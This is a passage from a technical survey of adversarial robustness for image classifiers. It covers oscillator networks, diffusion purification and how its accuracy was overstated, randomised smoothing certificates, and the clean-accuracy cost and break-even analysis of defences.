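The re-evaluation also contained an error at first. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed the limit. Stanislav Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program, a useful precaution for any multi-stage attack.

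### Oscillating neurons

The most striking recent claim of robustness without adversarial training comes from Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network represents features as oscillators, each a small arrow of length 1 that can rotate. At every step, an arrow x turns according to

x ← Π( x + γ · [ Ωx + Proj( y + Σⱼ Jⱼxⱼ ) ] ).

Here Ω is the arrow's own learned rotation, y the influence of the image, xⱼ the neighbouring arrows and Jⱼ the learned strength of their pull. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow, γ is the step size, and Π restores the length to 1. Because neighbours pull on each other, a disturbance in a few arrows should die out. The updates are message passing on a grid, with three rounds in each of three blocks. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from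 another, and then learns to classify.

The network reached 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 76.63%, compared with 74.97% for the best adversarially trained vision transformer. Its estimated training compute was 358 times lower than that of the leaderboard's top network. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 50.44%. Because the oscillators start from random positions, Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for random defences. This version runs two untargeted APGD attacks, here with 20 random draws per step, and omits targeted APGD, FAB and Square.

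Most of their other checks look reassuring. Accuracy was 81.81% under Square, higher than under the white-box attacks, as expected for a black-box attack. Under PGD with five restarts, it fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100. But adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, with no knowledge of the oscillators, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, so the network's robust accuracy is at most that, not 76.63%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

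The results are also very sensitive to the settings. When the arrows could rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that four dimensions give the attacker enough freedom to get around the neighbours' pull. It is equally possible that the two-dimensional version just has worse gradients. Transferring attacks from the four-dimensional version to the two-dimensional one would help to decide between these explanations, since the two are much more alike than either is to a ResNet-50. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without randomness, which scored 76.81% and could be tested with the full AutoAttack.

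### Rescaling features on top of adversarial training

Gonçalves and colleagues make a smaller change. Their module, called A3, sits near the end of an adversarially trained network and multiplies each feature channel by a factor between 0 and 1. A learned mask m, close to 0 or 1 for each channel, divides the channels into two groups. If s₁ is the total size of all features and s₂ the size of those with m = 1, the module computes

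f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the channels with m = 1 by 1 − f and the others by f. During training, it also computes an amplified version, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. The loss rewards the network when the weakened features give better answers than the amplified ones. Only the weakened features count at test time.

A3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, a stronger test (from 44.28% to 47.28%). On a WideResNet-34-10, the gain under AutoAttack was 3.4 points. Combined with TRADES or MART, A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 2.3 points across the two networks.

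A test with the module switched off after training helps explain the difference. The ResNet-18 scored 51.56% under PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Switching the module on added 7.1 points under PGD but less than 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the real gain therefore came from the changed training, while the rescaling mainly made PGD less effective. The mask is differentiable, but its values are so close to 0 or 1 that it may still pass on little gradient. An obvious adaptive test would compute attacks with the module off and apply them to the full network.

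The same problem is clearer in two earlier modules that suppress channels, CAS and CIFS. In the same comparison, CAS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.9, while CIFS raised it under PGD by 2.2 points and lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.6.

### Adding to adversarial training or replacing it

| Structure | Relation to adversarial training | Lowest reported robust accuracy | Same network without the structure |
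|---|---|---|---|
| Part labels | Addition | 39.1% (ImageNet) | 38.1% |
| A3, ResNet-18 | Addition | 47.28% | 44.28% |
| Stable neural ODE | Addition | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all, ResNet-18 | Addition | 0.16% | Not reported |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Replacement | 10.9% | Not reported |
| Oscillating neurons | Replacement | 70.59% | Not applicable |
| PeerNets | Replacement | No adequate white-box test | – |
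| Mini-batch graphs | Replacement | No adequate white-box test | – |

The figures are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, unless marked otherwise in the table, and for ImageNet at 4/255. Among the additions, part labels have the most trustworthy evidence, because the finished classifier is an ordinary network. They are worth trying on ImageNet, where the annotations already exist. A3 adds only about 2% more parameters to a ResNet-18, but simpler measures can achieve more. Weight averaging alone added about six points to Pan's ResNet-18, which started from almost the same AutoAttack accuracy. Nobody has shown that A3 still helps when weight averaging is already used.

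None of the replacements has yet withstood a strong adaptive attack. The oscillator network is the only one with a high score after white-box tests, and a simple transfer attack has lowered that score by six points. Replacements are also riskier than additions. When transferred images got past the neural ODE block, the adversarially trained network underneath still classified 64% of them correctly. Ensemble Everything Everywhere had no such network, and its accuracy fell to 11%.

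## Purifying or randomising the input

Purification cleans each image before classification, usually with a generative model. The designs described so far change the classifier or its training, but purification can protect an existing network without changing or retraining it. It also doesn't require the developer to choose a norm in advance, as adversarial training does. Other defences at this stage alter the image at random or try to detect and reject attacked images.

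### How diffusion purification works

Early purifiers such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did badly once Athalye and colleagues attacked them with suitable gradients. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the older generative models with a diffusion model. Their defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the submitted image xₐ, giving √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is standard normal noise and α is a number between 0 and 1. It falls as the diffusion time t* rises, so a later time means more noise.
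2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1 on a scale where 1 is pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, roughly five times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

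Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise is added. But noise destroys the content that the classifier needs. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The theorem gives no guarantee for any single image, so the evidence for DiffPure's robustness came from testing it against attacks.

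With a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 test images. In the paper's comparison, the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24% robust accuracy.

### Why the first results were too high

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores each step's intermediate results, which soon exhausts a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

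Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps and backpropagated through those steps directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. The shortened process is also an approximation, so the true accuracy could be even lower.

Accuracy in the same study also depended on the attack, at 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression hardly change an image, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, so the identity function gives a poor gradient.

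Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximation. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest during backpropagation, which roughly doubles the running time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier implementations of checkpointing. In one implementation, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. With corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, they measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that used the same scoring.

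### How many random draws to test

That scoring was flawed because it purified the final attacked image only once. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same image may be classified correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If an image is misclassified on 5% of draws, a single test will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that one draw understates this risk.

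Kassis and colleagues therefore used two other criteria, each with ten purified copies. Under the stricter one, the attack succeeds if any copy is misclassified, while under the other it succeeds only if the majority vote is wrong. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, averaged the classifier's output over 50 copies of each saved image.

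| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradients | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer denoising steps | Mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One draw | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any of 10 draws may fail | 17.19% |

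All rows are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The evaluators used different classifiers and samples of 256 to 512 images, so differences of a few points between rows mean little, but the fall from about 70% to the forties is much larger than that.

The 17.19% figure needs careful interpretation because Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies at each step of the attack and stopped at the first success, which gave the attacker many more than ten chances per image. Du and colleagues warn that this practice can overstate an attack's strength. When they ran DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purifiers, and rescored its images with 50 fresh draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that the attack's developers had reported. The 17.19% figure suits a system that lets people resubmit an image freely, such as a spam filter, but 39% to 43% is the better estimate for a system that takes a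 vote. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.73%.

Results on ImageNet fell too. For a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% robust accuracy, while Du and colleagues measured 22% on 100 images. For another purifier, which used an energy-based model and 1,500 sampling steps, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.80% under BPDA but only 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

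DiffPure's results for small ℓ2 changes have held up better. At a budget of 0.5, the original figure was 78.58%, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with exact gradients and 50 draws.

### Where the robustness comes from

Kassis and colleagues point out that the diffusion model in DiffPure is itself a neural network, so an attacker with correct gradients can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the usual explanation of why DiffPure works, which was that the diffusion model moves an attacked image back to the realistic images it has learned.

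There is good evidence that much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. In the original experiments, even under the weaker attack, robust accuracy was only 39.86% with a deterministic denoising path, compared with 70.64% with a random one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws as well, and concluded that these models evade effective attack directions but cannot remove the perturbation.

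Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so this result is not comparable with those in the table above. It also reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%, so it gives no reason to prefer either defence.

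### Purifiers from 2026

Papers on newer purifiers report much higher accuracies, but mostly under attacks already known to be too weak against DiffPure. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 64.97% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for an adversarially trained network. That 1.6-point lead is not convincing, because AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 17 points relative to PGD with EOT. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and reports 69.08% under a 20-step BPDA attack. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA, twice its accuracy under exact gradients.

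The most thorough of these evaluations is in Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. TARO repeatedly adds noise to the image, denoises it and moves the image towards the result. It uses at least two noise levels. If u_c is the image denoised after heavy noise and u_f the image denoised after light noise, the target is

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

The heavy noise hides more of the attack, while the light noise keeps more detail. Setting γ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two, which restores more detail. In the main test, with 20 PGD steps and an approximate gradient through the loop, a version with two noise levels kept 88.27% accuracy. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full loop with AutoAttack and EOT, the same version kept 71.09%. A version that adds a learned model of typical adversarial changes kept 87.50%.

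The full-loop test used only 128 images, so the 71.09% has a standard error of four points. No outside team appears to have repeated the test. TARO's accuracy also dropped 17 points under a more complete attack, and earlier purifiers had similar drops before falling further. TARO is therefore worth testing independently, but it is not yet a safe replacement for adversarial training.

### Random transformations and detectors

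A simpler defence resizes, crops, pads or recolours the image at random. The standard attack on such defences is EOT, which defeated the random resizing and padding described earlier. A wider range of transformations makes the gradient noisier and the attack slower, but it also makes ordinary images harder to classify. If the defence applies only one random transformation per image, an attacker may also succeed by resubmitting the same image.

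Some defences aim to detect attacked images and refuse to classify them. Attackers usually respond by searching for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues did against *The Odds are Odd*. Detectors also reject some unaltered images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives a million unaltered images a day would refuse 10,000 of them, so any claim for a detector should include both its false-alarm rate and its detection rate.

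### From random noise to a proof

Randomness can obstruct attacks, and it can also make a classifier's robustness provable. Randomised smoothing adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight bound on how far an attacker must alter the image to change that answer.

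Let f be the original classifier and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Around an image x, f answers A (the most common class) with probability p_A, and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attack has an ℓ2 length below

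R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If an attacker adds a change δ of length r, the noisy copies spread around x + δ instead of x. The proof has to cover every classifier with these values of p_A and p_B, including the one that is easiest to attack.

For a noisy copy at point v, the attack multiplies its probability density by exp(δ·(v − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)). This factor depends only on how far v lies from x in the direction of δ. Copies far along that direction become more common, and copies on the opposite side become rarer. In the worst case for the defender, f therefore answers A only up to some distance c along δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse. The bound then follows in four steps:

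1. Before the attack, the probability of A is Φ(c/σ). This equals p_A, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
2. The attack moves the centre of the noise by r towards that boundary. The probability of A can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), but no lower.
3. By the same reasoning, f answers B at the far end in the worst case, and the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
4. A still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives r < R.

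Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 6% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) is −1.55, so R = 0.25 × 2.84, or about 0.71. An attack of length 0.5 could at worst reduce the "cat" share to 61% and raise the "dog" share to 29%. At length 0.71 both shares could reach about 45%, so the guarantee ends there.

Evaluators often replace p_B with 1 − p_A, the largest probability the runner-up class could have, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives a slightly smaller radius of 0.64 in the example.

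### Sampling and the chance of error

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it. The evaluator uses a small sample of noisy copies to choose the candidate class, then counts how often f predicts that class on a larger, independent sample. From this count, the evaluator calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that p_A very probably exceeds. If the bound is not above one half, the evaluator issues no certificate.

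*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses typical settings of 10,000 noisy copies and an error level of 0.001. If 9,000 of the copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.89, and the certified radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61. Sampling error has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a false certificate for each image, so the expected number of false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten.

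The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is 0.9993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.60. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, so covering that ℓ∞ budget would take more samples or more noise. The radius of 0.71 in the example guarantees resistance to ℓ∞ changes only up to about 3.3/255.

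Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least that radius. More noise raises the largest possible radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so developers must choose the noise level σ for the radius they care about. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise level from image to image and reports strong results at both small and large radii with a modest increase in computation.

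### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Smoothing needs a classifier that recognises very noisy images, and ordinary networks do this badly. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier, without retraining either, and certified 71% at the same radius. This was 14 percentage points above the previous best of any method and 30 above earlier attempts with a denoiser.

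Like DiffPure, the defence adds noise, removes it and classifies the result. The vote over thousands of noisy copies and the confidence bound make it a certified defence. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as f and does not depend on how they work. An attacker may therefore steer the diffusion model as Kassis and colleagues describe, but cannot change a certified answer with a perturbation shorter than R unless sampling error has made the certificate false.

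A denoised image still differs from the clean photographs on which the classifier was trained. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 2.7 points at a radius of 0.75 and by 3.8 points at 1.00, which the paper reports as the best results at those radii. An older method, which trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, still had higher certified accuracy at radii below 0.50. The best method depends on the radius, so a certified accuracy figure is incomplete unless the radius is given.

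*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising process. On 250 ImageNet images, taking five votes instead of one raised the method's certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Interval bounds and certified training

Interval bound propagation can prove robustness to ℓ∞ attacks without random sampling. It starts with each pixel's permitted range, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. The computed ranges are often much too wide, because the method does not track how neurons depend on the same pixels. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to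 0.2. Certified training counters this by computing the loss from the worst logits within the bounds, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. This restricts what the network can learn and usually lowers its clean accuracy.

RobustBench lists one certified network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a five-layer convolutional network from 2020. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, and it is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Adversarially trained networks have no comparable lower bound, but the leaderboard's top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. The 2020 network does not show what current certified training can achieve.

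### Weighing proofs against attack results

According to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), stronger attacks give stronger empirical evidence, while a certificate gives a guarantee for an individual image under the method's assumptions. DiffPure's measured accuracy, for example, fell by more than 20 points without any change to the defence, whereas a new attack cannot lower a correctly computed certified accuracy.

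The guarantee is narrow, however. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, which matches the 71.0% that the best adversarially trained vision transformer keeps under AutoAttack, but the threat models are very different. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, changes each value by a third of one step out of 255, while the transformer's ℓ∞ budget allows four steps for every value. But the ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the whole change on a single value.

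Certificates also require a lot of computation at test time. The ImageNet version of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* has a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and certification runs both on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. A user who wants only a label can use fewer copies, but gets a weaker certificate or none. Kassis and colleagues regard certification as too slow for practical use and object that many imperceptible changes exceed the certified radius. The second objection applies equally to robust accuracy at 8/255, which also covers only one norm and budget.

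A robustness proof can be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that a test suite called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established neural-network verifiers. It is therefore worth running AutoAttack on a certified network, because a successful attack on an image with a deterministic certificate would reveal an error in the proof or the code.

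## Measuring the cost in clean accuracy

The drop in clean accuracy from a defence is a standard model's accuracy on unaltered images minus the defended model's. Papers on defences nearly always report the defended model's accuracy, but many don't include a standard model for comparison, so readers have to find one themselves. The measured drop depends heavily on which model they choose.

### One network and three references

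The CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with 20 million generated images has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy, so it misclassifies about 76 of every 1,000 unaltered images. Three standard models could serve as its reference:

| Standard model | Clean accuracy | Gap | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard | 94.78% | 2.3 points | 52 |
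| WideResNet-28-10, published figure | 96.0% | 3.6 points | 40 |
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 99.5% | 7.1 points | 5 |

A gap of 2.3 points means that the robust network makes 23 more errors per 1,000 images than the standard model on RobustBench, an increase of 45%. It makes 15 times as many errors as the best model.

The 96.0% figure comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which introduced the architecture. The two standard WideResNets differ by 1.2 points, about half the smallest gap in the table. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is too small to explain this, so the difference probably comes from how the two networks were trained.

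The best model is a large vision transformer from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), pre-trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. A smaller transformer in the same paper, pre-trained only on ImageNet, reached 98.13%. Much of the 7.1-point gap therefore comes from a different architecture and more data.

The right standard model to compare against depends on the question. A researcher measuring how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training needs one with the same architecture and training data as the robust model. Neither WideResNet in the table quite meets this requirement, because the robust network was also trained on the generated images. Someone choosing a classifier for a product should compare against the best standard model they could run.

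The choice of reference can determine whether robust training appears to lower or raise clean accuracy. The model list published by Croce and colleagues includes another WideResNet-28-10, which Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its clean accuracy is 95.16%, which is 0.4 points above the leaderboard's standard model but 0.8 points below the published figure.

### The gap across the leaderboard

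Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the gap for 186 RobustBench entries in four settings. The references include the best and the median standard model on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and the best model available by the year in which each robust network appeared. Bunzel also looked up a standard model with the same architecture as each robust network, or a similar one if nobody had published a figure for the same one. The mean gaps, in percentage points, were:

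| Setting | Entries | Best model | Median model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 entries) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 entries) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 entries) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 entries) |

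Matching the architecture removes between a third and just over half of the gap to the best model. Matching the year hardly changes the gap, because the best CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020 and the best ImageNet model from 2022.

The averages include many old networks, and newer ones do better. On CIFAR-10, the ten entries with the highest robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks have clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best standard model on average, about half the gap for all 98 entries. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust entries are still 21.2 points below.

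### Errors and limits in VanillaBench

Of the 184 entries with an architecture match, 94 are compared with a similar architecture. For example, Bunzel compares the WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, for which Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

This substitution appears to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. A WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its reference. The reference must then be 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zagoruyko and Komodakis give no CIFAR-100 figure for the WideResNet-40-8, and their WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on that dataset.

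RobustBench lists six CIFAR-100 entries with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture and three more that combine it with a standard classifier. All nine seem to have received the wrong reference accuracy. Using 80.75% instead lowers the mean gap on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to about 14.0, which is the better figure to quote and almost exactly matches the gap for entries with the same architecture.

On ImageNet, one of the 30 "robust" entries is apparently the leaderboard's undefended ResNet-50, which has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's reported mean clean accuracy for this setting, 73.12%, can be reproduced only by including this network. Excluding it leaves 185 robust models overall and raises the mean ImageNet gap to a matched architecture from 8.5 to about 8.8 points. Bunzel also counts all 30 entries as exact matches, although some have a modified design, such as a convolutional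 stem.

The CIFAR-10 average includes five defences that nobody would use. Four of the 98 have less than 2% robust accuracy, and the certified network from 2020 has only 44.73% clean accuracy. Removing these five would only reduce the mean gap to the best model from 12.0 points to 11.7.

Bunzel reports separate reference accuracies for standard models without extra training data, but the best ones appear to be mislabelled. The best ImageNet figure is still 91.0%, the accuracy of CoCa, which its developers trained on two huge collections of captioned or labelled images, JFT-3B and ALIGN, according to *CoCa* (2022). The best CIFAR-10 figure is still 99.5%, the accuracy of the transformer pre-trained on JFT-300M. Bunzel acknowledges that the Papers with Code flag for extra training data may be imperfect.

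*VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack figure for robust accuracy, even where stronger attacks have produced a lower one. This affects which networks count as the most robust, but not the gaps in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse network first and includes the neural ODE network in the top ten, although both rank lower under the stronger attacks described earlier.

No entry is later than 2024. The vision transformer by Wu and colleagues has 95.76% clean accuracy, which is 3.7 points below the best CIFAR-10 model, a smaller gap than for any of the 98 entries. Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The figures above come from the tables, which match the leaderboard.

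### What to report

Most of these problems would disappear if developers trained their own reference model. A useful report on the cost of a defence would contain the following:

1. **A matched pair of networks.** Train the same architecture on the same images with and without the defence, including any generated images. Tune both with similar care and choose the number of epochs separately for each, since a schedule that suits adversarial training may not suit ordinary training.
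2. **Clean and robust accuracy for both networks**, on the same test images. If the clean gap is small, count the images that only one of the two gets right, as in the paired comparison described earlier.
3. **Results at several budgets**, for example 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Train a separate network for each budget as well as testing one network at all of them, because a user who needs only 4/255 may not have to pay for 8/255.
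4. **Accuracy for each class**, clean and under attack.
5. **The compute for training and for classifying an image.** Adversarial training mainly makes training more expensive, while purification and voting make every classification more expensive.

Per-class results matter because an average can hide a class on which the network is nearly useless. Benz and colleagues, cited in *GF-Score* (2026), found that robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cats and deer are the most vulnerable classes in CIFAR-10. In ImageNet experiments, *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that adversarial training raised the clean error and widened the existing differences in clean accuracy between classes.

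Estimating per-class accuracy reliably takes enough test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a robust accuracy of 50% for one class has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which raises the standard error to 5 points. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, or about five per class, which is far too few to judge a single class.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in ordinary bad conditions, which the clean test set doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of corruption in that test set. A developer whose cameras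 work outdoors should still test accuracy in fog.

### How many attacks justify the cost

Clean accuracy describes a system that nobody attacks, and robust accuracy one in which every input is attacked. Most systems are somewhere in between. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, combine the two figures into one. If an attacker alters a fraction q of the inputs, a network with clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r classifies this share correctly:

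(1 − q) · a + q · r.

Let a₀ and r₀ be the accuracies of the standard network, and a₁ and r₁ those of the robust one. The robust network loses a₀ − a₁ on each unaltered input and gains r₁ − r₀ on each attacked one. The two networks make equally many errors when (1 − q)(a₀ − a₁) = q(r₁ − r₀), which gives the break-even point:

q* = (a₀ − a₁) / ((a₀ − a₁) + (r₁ − r₀)).

For the WideResNet-28-10 and the leaderboard's standard model, q* is 2.34/(2.34 + 67.31), or 3.4%. If attackers alter a larger share of the images, the robust network makes fewer errors overall. Compared with the published 96.0%, the break-even point is 5.0%, and compared with the best model it is 9.5%, assuming that both of these also score 0% under attack. The expected errors per 1,000 inputs are:

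| Share attacked | Robust network | Standard, 94.78% | Standard, 96.0% | Standard, 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 52 | 40 | 5 |
| 1% | 78 | 62 | 50 | 15 |
| 5% | 88 | 100 | 88 | 55 |
| 10% | 101 | 147 | 136 | 105 |

The break-even point, q*, is much more sensitive to the gap in clean accuracy than to the exact robust accuracy. If a stronger attack lowered the robust network's accuracy under attack from 67.31% to 60%, q* would rise only from 3.4% to 3.8%. Replacing the leaderboard's standard model with the published one has a larger effect.

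On harder tasks, attacks must be more frequent to justify a defence. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-28-10 by Wang, Pang and colleagues has 72.58% clean and 38.77% robust accuracy. Compared with an undefended network that has the published clean accuracy of 80.75% and fails on every attack, it improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than 17.4% of inputs. This threshold is more than three times the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10. Samsinger and colleagues calculate a threshold of about 17% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.3% clean accuracy compared with 95.2% for its standard version.

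The formula weights all errors equally. If an error on an attacked image does c times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the gain r₁ − r₀ must be multiplied by c. With c = 100, the break-even point for the CIFAR-10 example falls from 3.4% to about 0.035%, or one attacked image in 2,900. A robust network could therefore be justified for detecting very costly fraud, even if attacks are rare. It would be hard to justify for a photo-sorting app, where a successful attack does little harm.

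A higher running cost raises the break-even point. Suppose the robust network's extra running cost per image is 1% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. The defender pays this on every image, attacked or not, so the break-even point rises from 3.4% to (2.34 + 1)/(2.34 + 67.31), or 4.8%. For a defence that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image, the running cost alone may determine whether the defence is worth using.

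The value of q also depends on how attackers respond to the defence. In the model by Samsinger and colleagues, an attacker who faces no penalty for failure attacks whenever the chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the reward for success. The robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about 33% of attacked images, so it deters only attackers whose costs exceed about a third of the reward. Computing an attack usually costs little, so a rational attacker will attack every input within reach. If the share of inputs that attackers can reach is below q*, the standard network makes fewer errors than the robust one whatever the attackers do.

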